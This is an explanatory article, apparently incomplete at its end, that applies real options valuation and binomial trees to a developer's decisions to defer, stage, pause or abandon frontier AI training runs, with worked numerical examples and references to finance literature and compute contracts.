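# Real options and binomial trees for decisions to defer, stage, pause or halt frontier AI training runs

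## The value of waiting and what a training run commits

Real options valuation is a method from corporate finance for pricing the freedom to decide later. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business action such as starting, delaying, expanding or stopping a project. Economists developed the method for oil fields, factories and drug research, where a firm spends money it cannot recover and learns more as time passes. A frontier training run, which trains a model intended to be among the most capable in existence, is a similar investment. It can cost billions of dollars, nobody knows at the start what the finished model will earn, and the developer can often delay the start or stop partway.

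The standard tool is the binomial tree, a diagram in which a project's value moves up or down by a fixed factor at each time step, with a decision possible at every point. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show the underlying idea.

### Net present value and the right to wait

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn interest. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $110 in a year has a present value of $100. A project's net present value is the present value of all the cash it should bring in, with uncertain amounts weighted by their probabilities, minus its cost. Business schools teach the rule that a firm should invest if the net present value is above zero. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule is wrong whenever a firm cannot undo an investment but can postpone it.

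Suppose a developer can train a model for $9 billion, and the model will prove to be worth either $15 billion or $5 billion, with equal chance, depending on demand for AI services. (The figures are illustrative. The same run, costing 9 for a model worth 10 on average, serves as the example throughout, always in billions of dollars.) Committing now is worth

0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 − 9 = 1.

That is positive, so the textbook rule favors going ahead. Now suppose the developer can hold off until demand becomes clear, with no interest to account for and no cost of delay. If the model would be worth 15, the developer pays 9 and gains 6. If it would be worth only 5, the developer walks away. Waiting is worth

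0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

The extra 2 comes entirely from the bad case, where the developer avoids a loss of 4 that had a one-in-two chance of happening. Pindyck counts the lost option as a cost. Starting the run now gives up the option to start later, which is worth 3, so the full cost is 9 + 3 = 12, more than the model's average value of 10.

Assuming that waiting is free makes it look more valuable. In Pindyck's own example, a firm that waits loses a sale. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chance. At 10 percent interest, building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year gives up the first $100 sale but raises the net present value to $386. If the factory cost less than $642, though, the lost sale would outweigh the benefit of learning the price, and the firm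 should build at once.

The word "option" comes from financial markets. Copeland and Keenan (1998) explain that an option gives its holder the right to buy (a call option) or sell (a put option) an asset at a preset price within a preset period. Their oldest example is Aristotle's story of Thales, who expected a large olive harvest and paid a small sum for the right to rent olive presses at the usual rate. When the harvest came in, he rented the presses out for more. If the harvest had been poor, he would have lost only the small sum.

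The developer's chance to train the model is a call option, the right to pay 9 for an asset of uncertain value. Like any call, it is worth more when the spread of outcomes is wider. If the model will be worth 18 or 2 instead of 15 or 5, committing now is still worth 1, but waiting is worth 4.5.

### Where the theory came from

The idea of real options began as a by-product of Myers's (1976) attempt, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, to explain why firms do not borrow as much as they can. Part of the answer was that a firm's market value includes both the assets it already owns and chances to make further investments, which it will take up only if they look good when the time comes. Myers treated each chance as a call option on a real asset, with the future investment as the price of exercising it. The published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), called these chances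 "real options."

Myers had shown that the options were worth something. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to use them, and found that for reasonable inputs a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The working-paper version (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) considers a right to invest that never expires, in a project whose value varies randomly. With a discount rate of 2 percent, no expected growth, and a volatility (the yearly spread of proportional changes in value) of about 14 percent, their formula puts the threshold at exactly twice the cost. The right to invest in a project that would only break even today is then worth 25 cents per dollar of investment cost. These results depend heavily on how fast the project's value is expected to fall. If it shrinks by 5 percent a year on average, the right is worth only 6.3 cents,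 and the threshold drops to about 1.2 times the cost.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, then drew the separate strands of research together in a book.

### The basic options

The right to wait is one of several options a project can have. Trigeorgis's *Real Options* lists the common ones and calculates a project's full value as its net present value under a fixed plan plus the value of its options. In the small case, that is 1 + 2 = 3. The table shows the same run with one option at a time, each with an assumption invented to make the arithmetic possible.

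| Option | The right it gives | Assumption added to the example | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None: commit now and follow the plan | None | 1 |
| Defer | Start later, after learning more | Waiting is free and reveals demand | 3 |
| Stage | Pay in steps and decide again at each one | A first step costing 1 reveals demand; the rest costs 8 | 2.5 |
| Abandon | Stop and recover what can be saved | The developer can recover 7 of the 9 | 2 |
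| Expand | Spend more if things go well | After learning demand, the developer can pay 3 to raise the model's value by half | 3.25 |

The option to abandon is a put, because it amounts to a right to sell the project for whatever can be recovered. In the bad case, the developer gives up a model worth 5 and recovers 7. Halting a run permanently is abandonment. Trigeorgis also lists an option to shut down temporarily and restart, which is the closest match to pausing a run that the developer intends to resume.

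The values in the last column are not additive. A developer that can wait for free gains nothing from the right to recover 7, because it would never have started the losing run.

Staging can be worthwhile even when it raises the total cost, because the firm can stop if the first stage goes badly. Copeland and Keenan describe a $100 million factory that is equally likely to earn $150 million or $10 million, which gives it a net present value of minus $20 million. They put the value at $7.5 million under a plan to spend $10 million on a pilot first, then $110 million on the factory a year later if the pilot succeeds.

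### What a run commits, and when

Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects where money is spent in sequence, construction has a maximum speed, and no cash comes in until the project is complete. A training run fits this description fairly well, although its largest commitment may come long before the developer decides which model to train.

That commitment is to chips and power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will have, and that it plans around a low-growth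 scenario. An earlier version of the stock-market filing that gave these figures listed at least $475 billion in cloud computing, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic owes much of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers hold an option to cut back or leave at little or no notice, while Anthropic carries the fixed cost.

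Some computing contracts can be ended early. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Three months' notice at the full rate costs about $3.75 billion, so on those terms Anthropic had not yet committed to most of the total. SpaceX could also use the clause to take its chips back, possibly in the middle of a run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two companies have since enlarged the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion.

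If these contracts oblige a developer to pay for its chips whether or not it starts a run, the cost of starting is the value of whatever else the chips could have done, such as serving customers or running other experiments, rather than the bill. Forlini describes software that Anthropic uses to assign work across different chips and cloud providers, which should make it easier to find another use for the chips. A developer can also rent out capacity, as SpaceX was doing in May while training its own model, Grok 5, according to a passage of its filing quoted by Willison (2026). But chip time can't be stored, so a developer with fixed contracts and no good alternative use for its chips finds it cheap to start a run and expensive to wait.

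The 9 in the running example is therefore the commitment cost, the spending or lost alternative use that starting the run makes irrecoverable. That size is at least plausible, since Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though this covers all of its research and not one run.

Once developers have computing capacity, they usually begin with small trial runs. They train much smaller models with variants of the planned recipe and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. At this point the developer has used researchers' time and a small share of the computing. It can still choose the large model's size, data and design, and whether to train it at all. A dollar spent at this stage probably buys more useful information than a dollar spent later.

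The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data on a vast scale, occupying a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. The developer cannot recover the chip time already used, but the remaining time is still available. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's state, so they can stop a run and later resume from the last copy. A pause therefore need not destroy the work already done, though it leaves the developer with an unfinished model that earns nothing.

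In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The developer has already paid for pretraining in full, but it can still choose the tasks, decide how long to continue, or go back to an earlier checkpoint if the model develops unwanted behavior.

Developers test for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior during training, but the main safety evaluation needs a model that is close to finished. By then the developer has spent nearly all of the 9. If the model turns out to be worth only 5, the run loses 4 overall, but releasing the model still brings in 5, while shelving it brings in nothing. So disappointing news about demand, which would have stopped the run at the beginning, will hardly ever stop a release. Bad news about safety still could, and the developer can respond by retraining the model, restricting access to it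 or shelving it.

How far a developer can reverse a release depends on how it released the model. It can later restrict or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, although it cannot undo any harm done in the meantime. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

### When an option is worth something

Three conditions have to hold for any of these choices to have option value. There must be real uncertainty, the commitment must be at least partly irreversible, and information must arrive in time to change the choice. (Dias, in *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates*, attributes a similar list to Dixit and Pindyck, with leeway over timing as the final item.)

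The small case shows why each one is needed. If the model will be worth 11 or 9 instead of 15 or 5, the developer never regrets starting, and waiting is worth 1, the same as committing. If the developer can recover all 9 after bad news, starting today is also worth 3, so it gains nothing by waiting. And if demand becomes clear only after the deadline for starting, a developer that waits must still decide without knowing demand. Copeland and Keenan call a project a bet, not an option, when management cannot respond to what it learns.

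Uncertainty about demand can meet all three conditions. Uncertainty about safety is real but harder to fit in, because no traded asset rises and falls with the chance that a model is safe, so there is no market price to calibrate against. The irreversible loss may also be far larger than the developer's 9, and fall mostly on other people. McDonald and Siegel considered a loss of this kind in their 1982 paper, which opened with a canal through the Everglades whose damage to the ecosystem could not be undone. They concluded that the government should build only if the benefits exceeded the costs by some positive margin.

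The timing of information may be the hardest part of applying real options to training runs. A developer that waits can learn about demand by watching the market, but it may learn little about a model's safety unless someone does the research in the meantime. Some of the evidence may not exist until the model does, in which case the developer has to take on part of the risk to measure it. It is unclear whether the method still works when the uncertainty is about safety.

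## Solving a binomial tree for a run that can be deferred

In practice, a developer that waits usually learns about demand gradually and can reconsider each time news arrives, but the delay usually costs it something. A binomial tree can account for all this and still be small enough to solve by hand. For now, the only uncertainty is what the finished model would earn, and the calculation leaves out safety.

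The procedure comes from *Option Pricing* (Cox, Ross and Rubinstein, 1979). Six years earlier, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for the value of a share option, but deriving it took advanced mathematics. Following a suggestion from the economist William Sharpe, Cox and colleagues reached the same result with little more than algebra by assuming the share price can make only one of two moves in each short period. Their method also works when the owner may want to use the option before its last day, which matters for a developer deciding when to start a run.

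### Setting up the tree

Suppose the developer's right to start the run expires in one year, when its chip reservation lapses. If we divide the year into two six-month steps, the developer can start now, in six months or in twelve.

In each step, the project value V (the present value of what the finished model would earn) is multiplied by an up factor u or a down factor d. Both come from the volatility:

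u = e^(σ√h) and d = 1/u,

where σ is the yearly volatility, h is the length of a step in years, and e is about 2.718. The square root is there because random moves partly cancel out, so the spread of values after a year is only about 1.4 times the spread after six months. The example assumes a volatility of 57.3 percent. (Estimating it for a model that nobody has built is a problem of its own.) That makes σ√h equal to 0.573 × 0.707 = 0.405, so u = 1.5 and d = 2/3. A model worth 10 today will be worth either 15 or 6.67 in six months.

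Because d is the inverse of u, an up move and a down move, in either order, bring the value back to 10. The two branches rejoin there, so the value after a year is 22.5, 10 or 4.44. Smith (2005) shows in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems* that a 30-period tree has 465 nodes if its branches rejoin and more than a billion if every path is kept separate. Branches can be merged this way only if the future depends on the current value and not on the path that led to it.

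The last input is the interest factor R, the amount one dollar grows to over a step when lent without risk. At 2 percent per half-year, R = 1.02. R must lie between d and u, because if safe lending always beat the project, or always lost to it, a trader could make a certain profit by borrowing one to buy the other.

### Finding the weights

Each branch of the tree still needs a weight. Cox and colleagues found that the weights can be set without the developer's forecast of how likely demand is to rise, as long as people can trade an asset that moves in step with the project. This example assumes there is such an asset, a share that costs 10 today and will rise to 15 if the model's value rises or fall to 6.67 if it falls.

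A simpler right than the developer's is the right to start the run in exactly six months for 9, or never. It will be worth 15 − 9 = 6 after an up move and nothing after a down move. An investor can produce the same payoffs without owning the right. She buys 0.72 of a share for 7.20 and borrows 4.71 of that, on which she will owe 4.80 in six months. Her holding will be worth 10.80 after an up move, which leaves 6 once she repays the loan, and 4.80 after a down move, which leaves nothing.

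This is a replicating portfolio. It always pays the same as the right, so the right must cost the same as the portfolio, which is 7.20 − 4.71 = 2.49. If somebody offered 3 for the right, a trader could sell it to them, buy the portfolio for 2.49 and keep 0.51 whatever happened to demand.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let C be the value of the right today, and let Cu and Cd be its values after an up move and a down move. The investor buys *a* shares and lends an amount *b* (a negative *b* means borrowing), choosing them so that

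a × uV + R × b = Cu
a × dV + R × b = Cd.

Solving the two equations gives a = (Cu − Cd) / ((u − d)V) and b = (u × Cd − d × Cu) / ((u − d)R). The portfolio costs aV + b, which simplifies to

C = [p × Cu + (1 − p) × Cd] / R, where p = (R − d) / (u − d).

In the example, p = (1.02 − 0.667) / (1.5 − 0.667) = 0.424. The formula gives 0.424 × 6 / 1.02 = 2.49 for the simple right, as before.

The number p is the chance of an up move at which the project would earn exactly the safe rate of interest: 0.424 × 15 + 0.576 × 6.67 = 10.2, which is 10 plus 2 percent. It lies between 0 and 1 and works like a probability, but it is not a forecast. Economists call it the risk-neutral probability, because investors who didn't mind risk would accept the safe rate on every investment. Aalto University's lecture *Options pricing in binomial lattices* (2022) calls the name a misnomer, since p doesn't depend on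 any such investor.

The calculation doesn't need the forecast because the price of 10 already reflects it. An optimist and a pessimist may disagree about whether 10 is a good price for the project, but given that price, they must agree on what the right to start it is worth. The argument needs exactly two branches because an investor who can trade only shares and loans can match two outcomes but not three.

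It also needs the traded share, and most projects have no equivalent. Fernández (2002), in *Valuing Real Options*, objects that investors can hardly ever replicate a real option, and that without replication its value does depend on what the firm expects to earn. A common workaround is to treat the project itself as if it were traded at its estimated present value. Brandão, Dyer and Hahn (2005) adopt this approach from earlier work in *Using Binomial Decision Trees to Solve Real-Option Valuation Problems*, and the 10 in the example rests on the same assumption. The assumption seems tolerable for demand, because demand also moves the share prices of AI companies.

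### Working backward

The developer's decision today depends on what it would do in six months, which depends on what it would do in a year. Backward induction therefore starts at the last date, when waiting has no further value, and works back to the present. At each earlier node, the right is worth the larger of V − 9, the value of starting, and [p × Cu + (1 − p) × Cd] / R, the value of waiting.

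After a year, the developer starts the run if the model is worth more than 9 and otherwise lets the right lapse. The right is then worth 13.5 after two up moves, 1 after one up and one down move, and 0 after two down moves.

Six months in, after an up move, starting yields 15 − 9 = 6. Waiting is worth (0.424 × 13.5 + 0.576 × 1) / 1.02 = 6.176, so the developer waits. After a down move, starting would lose 2.33, while waiting is worth 0.424 × 1 / 1.02 = 0.416.

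Today, starting yields 1. Waiting is worth (0.424 × 6.176 + 0.576 × 0.416) / 1.02 = 2.80.

| Date | Moves so far | Project value | Start | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | None | 10 | 1 | 2.80 | Wait |
| Six months | Up | 15 | 6 | 6.18 | Wait |
| Six months | Down | 6.67 | −2.33 | 0.42 | Wait |
| One year | Up, up | 22.5 | 13.5 | – | Start |
| One year | One of each | 10 | 1 | – | Start |
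| One year | Down, down | 4.44 | −4.56 | – | Let the right lapse |

A developer that commits today therefore gives up a right worth 2.80 for a run worth 1.

### Why free waiting never ends early

The developer waits even after an up move, when it could pay 9 to train a model worth 15. By then it is sure to start the run at the end of the year, because even a down move would leave the model worth 10. Waiting therefore gains it only six months' interest on the 9, which raises the value from 6 to 6.18.

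Robert Merton showed in 1973 that this holds for any call option on a share that pays no dividends, as long as interest rates are positive, and Cox and colleagues repeat his argument. If such an option sold for only what its owner could get by exercising it, a trader could buy it, sell the share short, lend out the exercise price, and be certain of a profit. An owner who waits benefits from every rise in the share price, earns interest on the money not yet spent, and can still decide not to buy.

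The 2.80 breaks down in the same way. Starting now would yield 1. Paying the 9 a year later saves 0.35 in interest. The remaining 1.45 is the value of being able to skip the run if the model turns out to be worth only 4.44.

"Always wait until the last day" is bad advice for a developer. It follows from assuming that a model finished a year late would be worth as much as one finished on time.

### Adding the cost of delay

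When a share pays a dividend, its price falls by about that amount, and the holder of an option on it doesn't receive the money. A developer that postpones a run similarly misses whatever the model would have earned in the meantime. Baylor University's *Real Options-2*, a set of lecture notes, defines the dividend on a real option as the cash flow that the owner gives up before exercising it. The delay loss q expresses this dividend as the share of project value lost in each period of waiting.

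Damodaran's slides on valuing patents give a rule of thumb that a product with n years of earnings ahead loses 1/n of its value for each year of delay. By that rule, a model that would earn steadily for five years loses 10 percent of its value per half-year of delay, and one that would earn for only two years loses 25 percent. The rule assumes that the model goes out of date on the same day no matter when its developer starts, and rivals can make the loss larger.

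Cox and colleagues handle dividends by multiplying the value at each later node by 1 − q for each period elapsed. They do not change p. With a delay loss of 10 percent per period, the model is worth 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 after an up move and 6 after a down move. The three possible values after a year are 18.23, 8.10 and 3.60, and only the highest exceeds the cost.

After an up move, starting immediately yields 13.5 − 9 = 4.5, while waiting another six months is worth 0.424 × 9.225 / 1.02 = 3.83, so the developer should start. After a down move, the right to start the run is worthless, since even a recovery would bring the model's value back only to 8.10, below the cost of 9. Today, waiting is worth 0.424 × 4.5 / 1.02 = 1.87, while starting yields 1. The best plan is to wait six months, start if demand has risen, and otherwise drop the run.

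The freedom to start at six months adds value, since the right would be worth only 1.59 if the developer had to wait the full year before deciding. Damodaran reports that most practitioners prefer binomial trees to the Black-Scholes formula for real options because such options are usually exercised early.

A small delay loss is enough to justify starting early. After an up move, waiting saves the developer 0.18 in interest, so a delay loss of just over 1 percent on a model worth 15 would cancel the gain.

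If the delay loss rises to 25 percent per half-year, an up move takes the model's value only to 11.25, and starting then yields 2.25. Waiting is therefore worth 0.424 × 2.25 / 1.02 = 0.94 today. This is less than the 1 from starting immediately, so the developer should start now, even though there is a good chance it will regret doing so.

### The break-even

Somewhere between 10 and 25 percent, the developer is indifferent. In that range, it starts after an up move and drops the run after a down move, so waiting is worth 0.424 × [15(1 − q) − 9] / 1.02. Setting this equal to 1, the value of starting now, gives

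15(1 − q) − 9 = 1.02 / 0.424 = 2.406
1 − q = 11.406 / 15 = 0.760
q = 0.240.

If each half-year of delay costs more than about 24 percent of the model's value, the developer should start now. By Damodaran's rule, that corresponds to a model with about two years of earnings ahead of it. So for a model that will soon be out of date, the commercial case for waiting is weak even when demand is very uncertain. (Only the developer's own money counts in this calculation.)

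An analyst can also fix the delay loss and find the lowest estimated value of the model today that would justify starting the run at once. Cox and colleagues show that such a threshold always exists for an option on an asset that pays dividends.

| Delay loss per half-year | Value of waiting | Value of starting now | Best plan | Start now only if the model is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
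| None | 2.80 | 1 | Wait the full year | Never start early |
| 10% | 1.87 | 1 | Wait six months, then start if demand has risen | 12.65 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 1 | Start now | 9.88 |

With a 10 percent loss, the developer should wait until the model is worth about 1.4 times its cost, but with a 25 percent loss, about 1.1 times is enough.

All of this assumes that the developer learns by waiting, and Smith is not sure that a tree of project values can describe an option to delay. In an oil field, part of the uncertainty concerns operating costs, which a firm may learn about only by producing. Similarly, a developer won't find out whether its training recipe works at full scale by leaving its chips idle. The volatility in a deferral tree should therefore include only the uncertainty that waiting can resolve. If that volatility is 32 percent instead of 57 (so u = 1.25 and d = 0.8), then with a 10 percent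 delay loss waiting is worth 1.08, hardly more than starting now.

### How many steps to use

A two-step tree is enough to learn the method, but its answer is rough. Using shorter steps means recalculating u, d and R to keep the yearly volatility and interest rate the same. With no delay loss, the right is worth 3.31 using a single one-year step, 2.80 using two steps and 2.86 using four. These estimates fall above and below 2.84 as they converge on it, which is the value given by the Black-Scholes formula, equivalent to using infinitely many steps.

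Cox and colleagues measured how quickly this happens for a range of options on a $40 share. The largest error was $0.25 with five steps and $0.07 with 20, and the two methods agreed to the penny with 150. Smith cites the usual practice of using 30 or more steps for financial options, which is easy in a spreadsheet. For a training run, errors in the inputs are likely to matter far more than the number of steps.

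The delay loss needs rescaling too, from 10 percent per half-year to about 5.1 percent per quarter, because 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.9. With four quarterly steps, the right is again worth 1.87. The plan changes slightly, since after one good quarter waiting is worth 3.65 and starting is worth 3.64, practically the same.

The break-even is more sensitive, rising from 24 to about 29 percent per half-year if the developer can reconsider every quarter, because the developer can then get some news while losing only three months. Monthly decisions would raise it further. The 24 percent figure therefore applies only to a developer that decides twice a year. The length of a step should match how often the developer can act on what it learns, which may depend on when chips become available.

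### Common mistakes

The most tempting mistake is to put forecast probabilities on the branches and then discount at the safe rate. *The real options method*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), could easily lead readers to do this, because it lists the risk-free rate among the inputs and then tells users to work out the probability that an asset's value will rise, for instance because milestones are met, or fall because of setbacks.

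Suppose the developer thinks an up move has a 50 percent chance and uses 0.5 in place of 0.424. The value of free waiting rises from 2.80 to 3.72. With a 25 percent delay loss, the value of waiting rises from 0.94 to 1.10, so the developer would wait when it should start. An easy check is to apply the same weights to the project itself before any delay loss. The result is (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 6.67) / 1.02 = 10.62, but it should be 10, the project's value.

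Forecast probabilities should be paired with a discount rate that allows for risk, but the right rate is hard to find. With even odds, the project has an expected return of 8.3 percent per half-year. Discounting the free right to wait at that rate gives 3.30, which is still too high. Brandão and colleagues explain that the chance to make decisions changes how risky the cash flows are, so the project's own rate is no longer correct. In the example, the correct rate for the right to wait is 17.6 percent per half-year today, 17.4 percent after an up move and 20.3 percent after a down move. *Option Pricing in the Real World* develops a version of the binomial model that lets the discount rate change in this way. Done properly, discounting forecast probabilities at these rates gives the same value as using p with the safe rate, but takes more work. Smith and Nau showed in *Valuing Risky Projects*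 that option pricing and decision analysis also agree in general when both are done properly.

Another mistake is to count the delay loss twice. Some versions of the tree leave the project values unchanged and lower p instead, replacing R with R(1 − q) in the formula. For a 10 percent loss, p becomes 0.302. Either adjustment is acceptable, and the results get closer together as the steps get shorter. An analyst who makes both, perhaps by copying a formula for p from one source and a table of values from another, gets 1.33 for the right to wait instead of 1.87. The break-even falls from 24 percent to less than 14, so the analyst will tell some developers to start when they should wait. Subtracting the missed earnings as a separate cost after reducing the project values has the same effect.

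Another easy mistake is to treat a later start as free. The largest error comes from leaving out the delay loss, which values waiting at 2.80 when the true figure may be 0.94. The example also lets the developer pay 9 whenever it starts, so it earns interest on that money while it waits. Trigeorgis doesn't allow this in his own example of a deferred oil project, where an outlay of $104 million grows at 8 percent interest to $112.32 million a year later. If the cost of the run grows with interest in the same way, to 9.18 after six months and 9.36 after a year, the value of the right to wait at a 10 percent delay loss falls from 1.87 to 1.80, and the break-even falls from 24 to about 23 percent.

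Even that treats the future cost as known. Fernández criticizes Damodaran for making this assumption when valuing Home Depot's option to open a second store in France within five years. Damodaran took the store's cost to be 40 million euros, although nobody could know what it would cost by then. The price of chip time is at least as hard to predict, and if it falls, waiting becomes more attractive. But a developer may have to pay to keep its chips reserved while it waits. With a 10 percent delay loss, waiting is worth only 0.87 more than starting now, so if holding the reservation for six months costs more than that, the developer should start immediately.

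## Valuing a run in stages that can be stopped

A developer can't find out by waiting whether a new training method works at full scale, but it can avoid committing the whole budget up front by paying for the run in stages. Each payment buys the right to decide whether to fund the next stage.

Suppose for now that demand is settled and only the method is in doubt. The model will be worth 18 if the method scales and 2 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the model's average value is 10, and committing all 9 now is worth 10 − 9 = 1, as before. If the developer waits half a year without testing the method, a delay loss of 10 percent lowers the average value to 9, so waiting is worth 9 − 9 = 0.

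Now suppose the developer spends the half-year, and 0.5, on a pilot: a small run that settles whether the method scales. If it does, the model is worth 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 by then, and the developer gains 7.2 by paying the 9. If it doesn't, the developer drops the project. The plan is worth

0.5 × 7.2 / 1.02 − 0.5 = 3.03.

The developer should be willing to pay up to 2.53 for this pilot. Above that price, it would do better to commit straight away.

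### Learning by waiting and learning by spending

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, explains why the pilot beats waiting here even though waiting did well in the deferral tree. He separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material the work will take, and it shrinks only as the work goes on. Input cost uncertainty concerns prices and regulations, which change whether or not the firm is building. Both kinds make the right to invest more valuable, but technical uncertainty is a reason to start and input cost uncertainty is a reason to wait.

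He gives a small example of each. In the first, a project pays $2.80 on completion. The first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The firm would stop rather than spend $4 to receive $2.80, so starting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = 40 cents. If the firm had to finish, its expected cost would be $3 and it would lose 20 cents on average. In the second example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next period the cost will move to $2 or $4 with equal chance. Investing now earns 20 cents, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns an average of 0.5 × 1.20 = 60 cents.

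Pindyck then applied the full model to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an expected cost of $1,435. With technical uncertainty alone, a utility should have accepted an expected cost of at least $1,609, so the average plant was worth building. Uncertainty about outside costs, which came mostly from unpredictable regulation, pulled the limit below $1,300, and on his higher estimate below $900. On that higher estimate, it made sense to stop work on plants that were 40 percent complete. (He assumed that a utility could stop for free and resume later.)

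Uncertainty from outside the project dominated for nuclear plants, and Pindyck expected uncertainty about the project itself to dominate only in cases such as research programs. A training run that repeats a known recipe with more chips is close to construction, since its main unknowns are demand and the price of chip time, while a run that depends on an untried method is closer to research. The two kinds of uncertainty can overlap, because a developer may also learn that a method works by reading somebody else's paper.

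Pindyck built on Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, who asked when to keep funding a project that pays nothing until it is finished but that its owner can stop at any point. They assume that the owner's estimate of the final value follows a normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ shrinks in proportion to the expected remaining cost C. The owner should continue as long as the expected final value is above a cutoff m, which solves

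C = E[Y | Y ≥ m],

where Y is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In words, the average of Y, counting only the values above m, must equal the remaining cost.

The training run has C = 9, and a model worth 18 or 2 has a standard deviation of 8, so the formula gives m = 3.8. On these assumptions, the developer should start a run with an expected cost of 9 even if it expects the model to be worth only 4, although it would probably abandon such a run early. In the deferral tree with a 10 percent delay loss, it should start immediately only if the model is worth at least 12.65. The spread of outcomes is similar in the two cases, so the large difference comes mainly from how the developer learns.

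The figure of 3.8 depends on information arriving steadily as the money is spent. Roberts and Weitzman also considered projects where the most informative spending comes last. For a large project of this kind, the cutoff rises back toward the full cost, because the option to stop early is worth little if the owner has learned nothing by then. This is a problem for safety tests, most of which need a nearly finished model. If the owner can choose the order of the stages, it should start with the one that gives the most information per dollar.

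They treat stages that only provide information, such as a seismic test before drilling for oil, as a separate case. The pilot is one of these stages, because the developer could commit to the full run without it. Such tests are most useful when the decision is close. If the developer would go ahead whatever the pilot showed, running it would waste 0.5 and half a year.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a related result for firms that adopt AI rather than train it. In the model, a firm can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait to see how good the technology becomes. A pilot beats waiting exactly when it adds more to the expected value of the later deployment decision than it costs. Faster AI progress can make immediate deployment relatively less attractive if a system installed today would capture little of the improvement. In one numerical case, where the installed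 system captures a fifth of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it captures four-fifths, immediate deployment is best, at 0.358.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only two periods and no rivals. Tewari's pilot builds a known amount of skill inside the firm, whereas the developer's training pilot is a test that could come back negative. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

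### Paying in two steps

Even without a pilot, a developer may not have to commit the whole 9 at once. Suppose it pays 3 to begin, learns from the first part of the run whether the method scales, and then needs another 6 to finish. The first payment buys an option whose exercise price is the second payment. Since the developer can also decline to make the first payment, it starts with an option on an option, called a compound option. A run with five payments has the same structure with more layers of options.

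As with the deferral tree, the solution starts at the end. If the method scales, the developer pays 6 for a model worth 18 and gains 12. If it doesn't, finishing would cost 6 for a model worth 2, so the developer stops. Ignoring interest, the right to make the second payment is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, and buying it costs 3. The run is therefore worth 3, compared with 1 if the developer had to finish regardless of what it learned.

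The right to stop doesn't always make a project worth starting. Trigeorgis's oil project has a net present value of minus $4 million. He splits its cost into $44 million now and $64.8 million a year later, when the project will be worth either $180 million or $60 million. In the bad case the firm stops, which saves it only the $4.8 million by which the second payment exceeds the project's value. The option to stop therefore raises the net present value only to minus $1.33 million.

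Ignoring interest, the pilot plan in the training example is worth 3.1, slightly more than the two-step plan's 3. If the method fails, the developer loses only 0.5 with the pilot plan and 3 with the two-step plan, but only the pilot delays the run. If a half-year delay reduces the model's value by more than about 11 percent, the developer should start without the pilot.

All this assumes that a developer that stops really keeps the 6. If it has signed contracts for chips and power, it may owe much of the money anyway. Let f be the fraction of the last payment that it can save. When the method fails, stopping saves 6f, while finishing yields a model worth 2. Stopping pays only if

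6f > 2, or f > 1/3.

When f is above one third, the run is worth 3f at the start, which is 3 if the developer can save everything and 1.5 if it can save half. When f is one third or less, the value is back to 1, and the developer finishes the run even when it knows the run has failed.

Contracts that the developer signed before it considered this run also make starting look cheaper. With f at one third, the developer owes 4 of the last 6 whether or not it starts the run, so starting looks worth 5 instead of 1. The same contracts make the run harder to stop, because stopping would save only 2 of the last 6.

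If the developer can't cancel, f depends on what the remaining chip time is worth in its next best use, and f could exceed 1 if chips have become scarcer since the developer signed.

The value of that other use also depends on what went wrong. In Trigeorgis's oil example, the project's alternative use is worth $144 million after a good year and $72 million after a bad one. The option to switch raises the project's value from minus $4 million to $2.67 million, but the firm switches only after a bad year, when the alternative is worth least. Bad news about demand for AI would similarly reduce the value of both the model and the chips. The failure of a training method leaves demand for chips roughly unchanged, so the option to abandon should keep more of its value after a technical failure than after a slump in demand.

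### Market risk and private risk in one tree

A real run faces both a market risk (demand, which traded assets price) and a private risk (whether the method scales, which no traded asset tracks). Half a year from now, demand will have risen or fallen and the method will have worked or failed, so each step of the tree needs four branches.

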